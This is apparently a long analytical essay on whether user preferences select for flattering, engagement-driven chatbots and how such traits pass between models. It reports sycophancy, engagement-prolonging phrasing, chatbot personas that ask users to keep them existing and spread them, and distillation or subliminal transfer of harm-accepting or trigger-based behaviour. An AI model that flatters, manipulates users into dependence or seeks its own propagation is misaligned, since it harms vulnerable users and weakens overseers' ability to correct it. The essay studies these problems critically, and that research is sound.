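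The best-known evidence on how heavy use relates to well-being comes from studies of ChatGPT, a general assistant. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at MIT analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used it daily. They had expected that a more humanlike voice might affect people's emotional well-being, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious.

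The link between heavy use and poor outcomes doesn't show that one caused the other. Heavy use may crowd out friends and sleep, but people who are already lonely or unwell may also turn to a chatbot more. Both could be true of the same person. Researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use to separate these effects, but here people chose how much to use the chatbot.

A trial of this size also can't measure rare problems well. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". That would be 1.2 million of 800 million users, but only one or two of the trial's 981 participants.

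Earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In one dataset, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. A short daily conversation may help people who would be worse off after several hours, so these findings are compatible with the MIT results. They are weak evidence about apps whose users average more than an hour a day, or about chatbots trained to keep people talking.

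Chai's trials had most of what is needed to measure how training for engagement affects users. The company randomly assigned new users to a chatbot with or without a reward model and followed them for a month, so any difference between the groups could reasonably be attributed to the training signal. But Irvine and colleagues reported how long people chatted and whether they returned, not whether they felt better or worse. Asking users a few questions about loneliness and sleep at the end would have made the trials much more informative.

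Users have described the benefits in stronger terms than the studies do. Many fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI. When Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies", as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler recalled to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika later removed erotic role-play.

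These accounts deserve weight because users know things about their lives that can't be learned from session data. Some may have had no other help available. But people posted them when they were losing something they relied on, which is when dependence would be most visible. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and tested how its technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to make that choice.

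## Can developers refuse what users reward?

When Replika removed erotic role-play, some of its users grieved. OpenAI faced a similar reaction on a much larger scale in August 2025, after it replaced GPT-4o with a model that flattered people less. The aftermath tests whether flattery was only a training choice, which OpenAI could drop for good, or whether the market selects for it. If the market does, OpenAI should lose users by dropping flattery, and flattery should return, at OpenAI or at a rival.

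### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to *Egy korszak véget ér*, from the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health issues, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found it much improved in simulated crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

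OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o as soon as it launched GPT-5. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history. Within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman promised to watch how many people used the old model before deciding when to retire it.

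The backlash is weaker evidence that users like flattery than it seems. OpenAI had given users no time to prepare, and some complaints were unrelated to tone, such as those about paying users' limits on its slower reasoning models, which OpenAI had to raise. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". A novelist halfway through a book with GPT-4o would have had reason to protest even if GPT-5 was just as friendly. Users who missed GPT-4o's warmth also did not necessarily want a model to praise their bad plans.

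No one published how many people cancelled or used ChatGPT less, the number that matters most here. Altman told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had intense relationships with a model. OpenAI could have measured the effect of tone alone by giving randomly chosen users a version of GPT-5 that wrote like GPT-4o, but it has not released results from any such trial.

### Code Orange and code red

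On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that this work, done with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. On October 27 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even where a user sees it as a companion.

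Between those two dates, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and that ChatGPT could therefore be more of a friend again. Customers could now pick a personality like "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and Altman promised erotic conversations for adults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users had called the safer model colder and felt they had lost a friend.

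The 5% target for daily users came the same month, with a message from Turley declaring a "Code Orange". Turley blamed competition, but also wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. This is the closest match in the public record to the population-level prediction: a developer reduced a trait, its head of product saw users responding less well, and the company responded by setting staff a growth target. But this is one executive's diagnosis. Google's models were improving at the time, and a model can fail to connect because it is slow or dull, not only because it is less flattering.

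Altman went further with the December "code red". Schechner and colleagues report that he wanted the company to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. Staff were also to make better use of "user signals", which included one-click feedback, as they had in April.

The pressure and the training method both came back within four months of GPT-5's release. Whether sycophancy came back too depends on how OpenAI weighted the clicks against its other signals. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used after December or a series of sycophancy scores that would show the effect.

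### Warmer models and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI's release notes for the following months list several small changes to ChatGPT's manner. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant, the version that answers without a long pause to reason, "more conversational". In February it made the tone "more measured and grounded". In early March it cut caveats and dead ends from the next version, GPT-5.3 Instant, in response to user feedback. Less than two weeks later it reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing, such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…".

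With that last change, OpenAI removed a device for prolonging conversations three months after the code red. The phrases it cut resemble the "one more thing" hint, the most effective reply to a goodbye in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. A company that cared only about engagement would have kept them. OpenAI doesn't explain why it cut them. People may simply have complained, since a teaser at the end of an answer about tax forms is more irritating than one from a fictional companion.

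These changes went in both directions within weeks, which looks more like a company adjusting a product than steady pressure toward ever warmer models. But the models may still have been growing warmer overall, with these changes as small fluctuations, and the notes contain no measurements that would rule this out.

User preference affected how long models think before answering, as well as their tone. In January OpenAI reduced its reasoning model's default thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Less thinking can mean worse answers to hard questions. OpenAI described the setting as a balance between quality and speed, and let paying users choose a longer time.

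The company handled warmth in much the same way. By early 2026, users could choose a friendly base style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm separately. This lets the company keep the people who want a warm chatbot without giving one to everybody. But it also leaves part of the decision to users, and those who turn the warmth up may include the people most likely to come to depend on it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said that it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its 800 million weekly users, the number would be 800,000.

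The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it. After August 2025, free users could not select it, and subscribers had to pick it from a menu. If, hypothetically, one in twenty users paid for ChatGPT, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. That is still a small minority given how easy it was to switch, so most subscribers evidently didn't want GPT-4o's manner enough to change a setting.

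The minority was still vocal, sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman a week before the retirement. Some people began rebuilding it for themselves through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets outside programmers use its models, where GPT-4o remained available. Business and education customers also kept it until April 3 in custom versions of ChatGPT they had made, so attachment to an old model was not always emotional.

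OpenAI outlasted the revolt, but it took six months and concessions on warmth, choice and the use of clicks in training. No published evidence shows that it also gave in to users who wanted ChatGPT to agree with them when they were wrong. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* reports some users' complaints that ChatGPT flatters as much as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but five tests are too few to settle the question.

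### What OpenAI checks before a launch

Since the rollback of HH, OpenAI has added tests for faults related to sycophancy. One of them has a second model play a difficult user over a long conversation, and counts the share of ChatGPT's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for a model it released that August, gives results for several versions:

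| Version | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 90.1% |

The self-harm results improved a great deal in June and then worsened. The share of messages that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, an increase that OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. The emotional reliance results worsened by less, and OpenAI considered them comparable with the previous version's. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't measure how often the model breaks the policy in ordinary use.

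OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that a trial with real users had not shown an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring the model. As in April 2025, results from live users outweighed a warning from inside the company. But the April 2025 trial measured whether people liked the model, while this one measured whether it behaved badly. The second kind of trial can catch a fault that users enjoy, but it can miss rare faults if too few participants are in crisis.

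The report has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may privately run the sycophancy test it promised after the rollback, but outsiders can't use a private score to check whether the problem is returning. Measuring emotional reliance is a poor substitute for measuring sycophancy, because a chatbot can praise a foolish business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot.

Published rules do little unless developers test whether models follow them. The Model Spec's ban on sycophancy, for example, did little to stop the release of HH, a sycophantic model. The Spec's section on real-world ties is better supported, because OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance and reports the scores.

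### Does competition also reward restraint?

People who use a chatbot for companionship are only some of a developer's customers. A business that uses a model to check contracts or write software loses money when the model agrees with a mistake, which gives it reason to pay for accuracy over charm. Altman told reporters that OpenAI's API revenue, which comes from outside developers and businesses, roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5 came out. ChatGPT users were protesting over the same models at the time.

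This suggests that the two groups wanted different things, but it doesn't show that businesses were paying for less flattery. Platformer describes GPT-5 as better at coding, often faster and apparently less prone to making things up, and businesses could have been paying for any of these. Reduced flattery might then spread as a correlated trait, because it came in the same model as abilities that businesses wanted, much as GG's flattery had survived the rollback.

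Business demand also doesn't necessarily constrain the consumer product, because a developer can sell each group a different model. OpenAI already does this. When it updated ChatGPT in August 2026, users of its coding tool Codex stayed on the July versions.

Rinehart (2026) argues more broadly in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition now favors restraint, because the pressure to release new models has given companies a strong incentive to build better tools for aligning them, or making them behave as intended. The main example is Petri, an auditing agent that puts a model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sycophancy, sabotage and other faults. A second model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that engineers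 can improve step by step. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

The improvement is good evidence that developers can reduce these faults when they try, but much weaker evidence that competition made them try. Laboratories also faced pressure from lawsuits, journalists and their own researchers, all of which increased in 2025. Rinehart concedes that xAI "is a different story altogether", which weakens the argument because xAI competes in the same market. A score that covers many faults can also improve while one of them, such as flattery, stays the same.

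The wide range of results in the Meta study of undue agreement suggests that competition leaves developers a lot of freedom on this trait. Developers sold the models with the most undue agreement without having to fix them first, so customers must not have punished flattery severely. Claude models could hardly have stayed near zero from one generation to the next if candor had driven many customers away.

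Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, cites Rinehart's trend as "domestication working as advertised". On this view, companies, consumers and regulators all push for obedient and helpful AI, much as farmers bred docile animals. But Boudry adds that this pressure has made models helpful to the point of sycophancy. This concession matters here because a chatbot that always tries to please is well domesticated but still fails users who need it to disagree with them or refuse a request.

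Boudry also considers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objection that downstream platforms may select for engagement and so restore traits that the original developer removed. Boudry accepts that this can happen and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes for maximum appeal. The harm would then come from people pursuing profit, which is a reason to change what is profitable.

### Laws aimed at companion chatbots

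Lawmakers have started to require safeguards, mostly for companion chatbots and for children. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

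California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It also requires a procedure for suicidal users, and operators must remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so the potential cost grows with the number of people affected.

Both laws make it expensive for a company to have no crisis plan, but they do much less to limit the ordinary ways companies keep people engaged. A person who chats for 70 minutes a day, the reported average on Talkie and Xingye, might never see a three-hour reminder. A company can also add the reminder while still training its model to prolong conversations.

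Keeping minors out changes the incentive more directly, because a company can't profit from the engagement of people it doesn't admit. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It went bankrupt less than a year later, but the restriction may not have been the cause, because its computing costs already far exceeded its revenue.

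OpenAI has kept its teenage users and is building them a more restricted product. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, and by late January it was using software in most markets to guess which users were under 18. It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The model's extra training for teenagers steers it away from romantic role-play and from presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. For adults, the company was moving toward fewer refusals and a version based on "treating adults like adults". Restricting the product for teenagers has made it easier to loosen the rules for adults, but this approach depends on guessing ages correctly.

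### Investigations and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began a formal inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement. This kind of inquiry gathers information and carries no penalties by itself.

The FTC opened a broader investigation in summer 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays ABC's report that the agency is looking into unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, which can lead to civil penalties. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October. The agency has not said which conduct it is examining, so it is too early to tell whether the investigation covers training for engagement.

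The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. Raine, a California teenager, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before his death. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits by October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced several more that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Many of the earlier cases are now part of a coordinated proceeding in California.

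Lawsuits over deaths give a company a strong reason to detect crises and cut off dangerous conversations, but much less reason to stop flattering the millions of people who will never come to serious harm. Someone whose chatbot persuaded him to make a silly investment, or not to apologize to his sister, is unlikely to sue.

Governments have challenged the flattery more directly. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, British Columbia did so in September, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws over what AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) summarizes as a reckless pursuit of profit. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively said its products were safe when they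 were not. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency.

If courts accept that argument, evidence that a developer trained on return visits or clicks could be used against it in court, and internal memos about daily users would be exhibits. But a company can respond to a charge of deception either by making its product match its promises or by promising less. Published rules such as the Model Spec are promises of a kind, so lawyers may start advising developers to make them vaguer.

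The size of the penalty also matters. The states are following an approach that has already won $942 million from Meta. For OpenAI, the same sum would come to about $1.18 for each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025. A company might accept that cost to keep a version that people return to every day, unless a court also ordered it to change the product or more lawsuits followed.

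A penalty on OpenAI alone would also do nothing about a rival that flatters its users more. OpenAI responded that it wanted to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position is convenient for the accused company, but a developer would also ask for industry-wide policies if it believed that users would leave for a more flattering competitor.

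## Are favored traits passed on to later models and to other developers?

A flattering chatbot's success with users makes later models more flattering only if something carries the trait into them. In the earlier invented example, the company had five candidate versions that flattered users 37% of the time on average, and it released one that did so 50% of the time. If it builds its next candidates from scratch by the same method, they will again average 37%.

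Biologists calculate the lasting part with the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S

In the equation R = h²S, S is the selected parents' lead over the average, h² is the heritability, or the share of that lead that the offspring keep, and R is the change in the next generation. If S is 13 points and h² is 0.5, the next candidates will average 6.5 points higher, at 43.5%. Losses compound over generations. If nobody selects for flattery again, the 13-point lead will shrink to 1.6 points after three generations at a heritability of 0.5, but only to 9.5 points at 0.9.

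Developers have not published measurements of how strongly any commercial chatbot's manner is passed on to other models. The best clues come from open models and laboratory experiments, and the results differ greatly depending on how the traits are passed on.

### Reused weights

An exact copy of a model's weights behaves like the original, which is why GG was still flattering when it came back. But developers who build on a model usually train the copy further, which can change its behavior.

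Developers do much of this building in public on Hugging Face, the largest repository of open models, where they can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations long.

Laufer and colleagues measured relatedness from the models' descriptions, not from their weights or conversations. Each model on the site has tags that list its license, languages, task and other details. They counted the terms in each model's tags, gave rare terms more weight, and compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of tags use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. They got similar results from model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.

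Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, and two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than a parent and its child. The siblings must have been changing in the same direction, because random changes would have made them less alike than parent and child. For example, if every child kept 90% of its parent's traits and changed the rest at random, it would share 90% with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling.

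| Trait | Usual change from parent to child | How strong |
|---|---|---|
| License | From commercial or restrictive terms to permissive ones, or ones that require derivatives to stay open | 15% of children changed license, and 84% of the changes fit a single ordering |
| Language | From many languages to a few, usually including English | Developers list far fewer languages for children than for parents |
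| Documentation | Shorter and more standardized model cards | A child's card is about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives' cards say they were generated automatically |
| Task | From extracting features to generating text or images, then to classification and reinforcement learning | 23% of children changed task, and 95% of the changes fit a single ordering |

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market pressures and developers' habits explain these drifts. Some of the new licenses may violate the parent's terms. But selection would require models with some trait to leave more descendants than models without it, and a drift from parent to child doesn't show that. The dataset includes likes and downloads, so it could help test whether popular models' traits spread, but the study doesn't report such a test. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from software that writes the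 same boilerplate into every model card. The trees show that open models have long lines of descent, but they contain no evidence about whether later models keep a friendly or flattering manner.

Reward models provide better evidence that dispositions survive further training. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten reward models built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, favored "Freedom". More generally, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words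 about relationships lower.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing. In one series of experiments, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs of answers. Another team's reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the base model, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. These leanings were already present after pretraining and no user had chosen them, so the result concerns how traits in general persist.

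### Reused preferences

A developer can also keep its record of what people liked and train the next model on it. This recreates the pressure that produced a trait instead of copying the trait, so it can work even if the new model has a different design and none of the old weights.

Preference datasets can remain in use long after the models that wrote their answers are gone. In 2026, researchers were still analyzing Anthropic's early collection of crowdworkers' choices. Yang and colleagues found that in the preference data for all three of their open models, the chosen answers activated the internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. But training on those preferences often failed to make the models more sycophantic. Old preferences therefore pass traits on unevenly, and findings by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the same dataset can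 favor agreement on some subjects and discourage it on others.

An old reward model can serve the same purpose, but it may add biases from the model it was built on. If a company builds its reward model from Gemma, the scores may reflect Gemma's bias toward words about relationships as well as the raters' choices. Christian and colleagues expect this to influence chatbots trained on such scores, but they did not train any to test this.

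Whether reusing preference data counts as heredity depends on who has the data. A company with private click data can give all its models a style that its rivals' models lack, so the style is specific to that company's line of models. If every developer trains on the same public dataset, their models may come to resemble one another regardless of lineage.

### Training on another model's answers

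In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's output. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so traits can pass this way between models from different companies.

Student models pick up their teacher's style along with its skills. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students reproduced their own teacher's characteristic sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech more than those of other candidate teachers. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a coding model that was trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work and adopted Claude's full range of actions, though it relied more heavily on a few of them.

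Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether a disposition also passes to other models through answers unrelated to it. They trained two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harming people when that served its assigned goal and one to avoid it. When tested on such choices, the first avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the second 56.3%. Both then answered the same science and knowledge questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, none of which involved a harmful request or a refusal, and trained smaller models on the answers from one version or the other.

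The students diverged in the same direction as their teachers. The teachers' gap in harm avoidance was 31.4 percentage points. The gap was 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B students and 23.5 for students based on Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, or about 88% and 75% of the teachers' gap. These high shares are a rough counterpart to heritability. But when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and Granite students hardly differed at all.

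Much of the signal was in about 2% of the text, at positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones like "how" and "rather". Leaving those positions out of training removed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the effect. Later preference training made students more careful about harm, but those with the harm-accepting teacher remained less careful than those with an ordinary one.

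Flattery might pass to student models in the same way, though usually more openly, because answers to everyday questions contain the flattery itself. This may have happened in Yang and colleagues' three models, which learned partly from answers that commercial models wrote. As a first check, the researchers scored a separate collection of human preferences, and it activated the sycophancy direction less than either the instruction-tuning or the preference data did. This is consistent with sycophancy passing from commercial models to open ones, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to establish that it did. Testing this properly would require the commercial models' training recipes, which their developers keep secret.

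### Traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger form of transmission, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

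Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open ones. It worked when teacher and student had the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount δ. Its output on any input then differs from the starting model's by about Jδ, where J records how the output responds to small changes in the weights. If a student at the starting weights takes a training step of size η to close that gap, its weights change by

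ηJᵀJδ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of this change with δ, which measures how far the two point the same way, is η‖Jδ‖². That can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student toward the teacher's weights or at worst not away from them. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

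Later experiments mostly support the condition but also weaken it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled copy's answers to unrelated requests. But a student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

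*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between different models, though it was usually much weaker than between identical ones. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than any control did, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, and the median gain was less than one point. Part of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. Number lists that matched only those frequencies kept 40–92% of the effect in same-model Pythia pairs.

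Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer when they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on its text. With this method, a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. A developer can use the method with its own models or with open ones, but usually not with a rival's chatbot, which normally returns only text.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student with its usual system prompt, and it then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favorite animals. Without the prompt, the figure fell to 13%, close to the 9% baseline. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues later found one in a different model. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, report that students sometimes develop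 a preference for something similar to what the teacher prefers rather than the same thing, and some of Nief and colleagues' wolf-trained students preferred wolverines.

Distillation also seems to pass on general habits better than rare ones. The teacher models in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) refused almost every request that contained a secret trigger, but students trained on their text inherited little of this behavior. A chatbot's warmth toward everyone might therefore pass to later models more easily than flattery aimed only at gullible users, like that of the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of simulated users.

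Subliminal learning is probably a minor way for a trait as visible as flattery to pass from one model to another. It would matter most to a developer who had carefully removed flattering answers from the training data and assumed that this was enough to keep the trait out.

### Chatbots as characters in the training data

People post their conversations with chatbots online, and developers train new models on text from the web. Anthropic describes language models as something like actors or authors, who learn in pretraining to play many characters based on the real people and fictional figures in their data. A later model could learn to play a much-discussed chatbot as one of these characters.

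The usual example is Sydney, the volatile character that users met in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People have since gotten Llama models to write as Sydney, and a forum called "freesydney" publicizes the character. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B has also imitated Jabberwacky, a chatbot from the 1990s, with little prompting.

These cases show that a later model can reproduce an earlier chatbot's character without inheriting any of its weights, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. Llama can also imitate Barack Obama on request, so its ability to play Sydney when asked shows only that it has learned about Sydney. Web text passes on a chatbot's favored manner only if it changes how later models behave with people who haven't asked for a character. Some assistants have mistakenly told users that OpenAI made them, which is closer to such a change, but that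 is a false claim about their origin rather than a manner users liked.

Attention might also affect which characters later models learn. Some chatbots, often under the name Nova, have told users that they want to go on existing and asked them to spread the word. Imagine another character, Stella, that believes it is conscious but denies it and asks the user to delete the conversation. Nova's conversations end up on forums and in training data, and they shape what other users expect from a chatbot, while Stella's disappear. Later models would then learn much more about Nova than about Stella, even if the two were equally common at first.

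This argument is plausible but hard to test from what people post. Only Nova leaves a record, so we would see many Novas and no Stellas even if neither affected later models.

### Personas that users repost

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published by Lopez in September 2025, gave the most detailed description of chatbot characters that seem to spread through their users. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and repeatedly found users who announced that ChatGPT had "awakened", then began posting long texts, mostly written by the chatbot, about spirals, recursion and its own consciousness. Some users also shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to call up similar characters in other people's chats, and "spores", which are files that preserve a particular character for reuse elsewhere. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of the cases developed into projects of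 this kind.

Both the posts and the seeds, which are prompts used to produce a character, exist. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT running GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of character. Users also moved characters to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion. Characters can therefore spread between developers without access to weights or training data, but only for as long as someone keeps supplying the prompt.

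It is less clear that transmission explains the wave of cases. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, and therefore blames the late-March update of GPT-4o, the version OpenAI later restored, more than HH. Nearly all cases began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o, which Lopez considers almost the only model that produced such characters unprompted. Many similar characters could therefore have come from one model's conversations with many receptive people, without spreading from user to user. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare new users who had seen a seed with similar users who had not.

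Many of the longer texts were explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models. No evidence shows that they succeeded. Nor has anyone shown that seeds improved through selection, with the more infectious ones displacing the rest. Users and chatbots designed and tested some seeds, so even a steady improvement could have come from design.

*Persona Parasitology* uses the comparison with parasites to make testable predictions. It treats the underlying pattern of information as the replicator and the persona as a symptom, so a friendly persona could belong to a harmful pattern. A pattern that spreads through long relationships should do best if its users stay well, whereas one that spreads through training data depends on a user only until the text is online. Distinct strains should therefore appear, each suited to its own route. The essay says that if the phenomenon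 still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. It is now late 2026, but nobody appears to have published a comparison that tests this.

### Imitation and mixed ancestry

Developers can also copy a popular manner on purpose. The clearest admitted case was within one company, when OpenAI said it had built what people liked about GPT-4o into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Developers who copy this way pass on the traits they notice and want. They can try to copy a model's warmth without its readiness to endorse bad plans, whereas training on the model's answers may transfer both.

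It is harder to establish that rival developers imitate each other. Answers on Chatbot Arena have become longer and more upbeat, but developers could have produced this trend by separately training on similar preferences.

Heavy copying between companies could also weaken selection by erasing the differences it acts on. If each new model's manner were the average of those of two earlier models picked at random, the variance between models would halve each generation, and only about 3% would remain after five. *Persona Parasitology* raises the related problem that users can remix personas so freely that a "strain" may never be as stable as a biological lineage.

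Yet culture evolves despite constant borrowing. Languages take words from one another, and a recipe can spread through restaurants with no common founder. A trait can spread this way without an unbroken line of descent. Suppose one of ten companies has a popular style, and each of the others has a 30% chance of adopting it with every new model. After five models, about 83% of the others will have it, even though none of their models descends from the original.

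This reply works if developers copy traits whole and prefer the ones that users like. Copying at random would not favor any trait, and blending traits would dilute even a popular one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured wide differences in undue agreement between models, which shows that copying has not made all models alike or spread flattery to every company.

Open models also mix less than the objection implies, at least in their recorded ancestry. Laufer and colleagues found that merges, which combine the weights of two or more models, were much rarer than other kinds of descent. But their family trees wouldn't include a teacher model if a developer had trained on its answers without recording it as a parent.

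### Which channels carry what users liked

To show that a channel passes on favored traits, researchers would need evidence that users preferred a trait and that a later model has it because of that channel. Reused preferences come closest to providing this evidence because they record what people chose. OpenAI's engineers repeatedly trained GPT-4o updates on users' side-by-side choices, and Chai trained for engagement year after year. But neither company has published a comparison that separates the effect of the old preferences from that of collecting new ones.

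OpenAI's statement about GPT-4o's warmth is good evidence that the company deliberately imitated it in newer models, though it gave no measurement of how much warmth those models kept. The return of GG showed that reused weights can preserve a favored manner, but GG was an old model put back into service, not a descendant.

Distillation has the best measurements of how faithfully traits are copied, but the weakest evidence connecting those traits to what users prefer. Researchers had installed the traits that passed from teacher to student, such as a tolerance for harm or a love of cats. A simple experiment could fill this gap. A developer could take two versions of a chatbot, one trained on users' clicks and one not, confirm that users prefer the first, and have both answer the same ordinary questions. It could then train students from several model families on each set of answers and measure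 how much of the difference in flattery remained.

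## How can selection among models be told apart from optimization by a developer?

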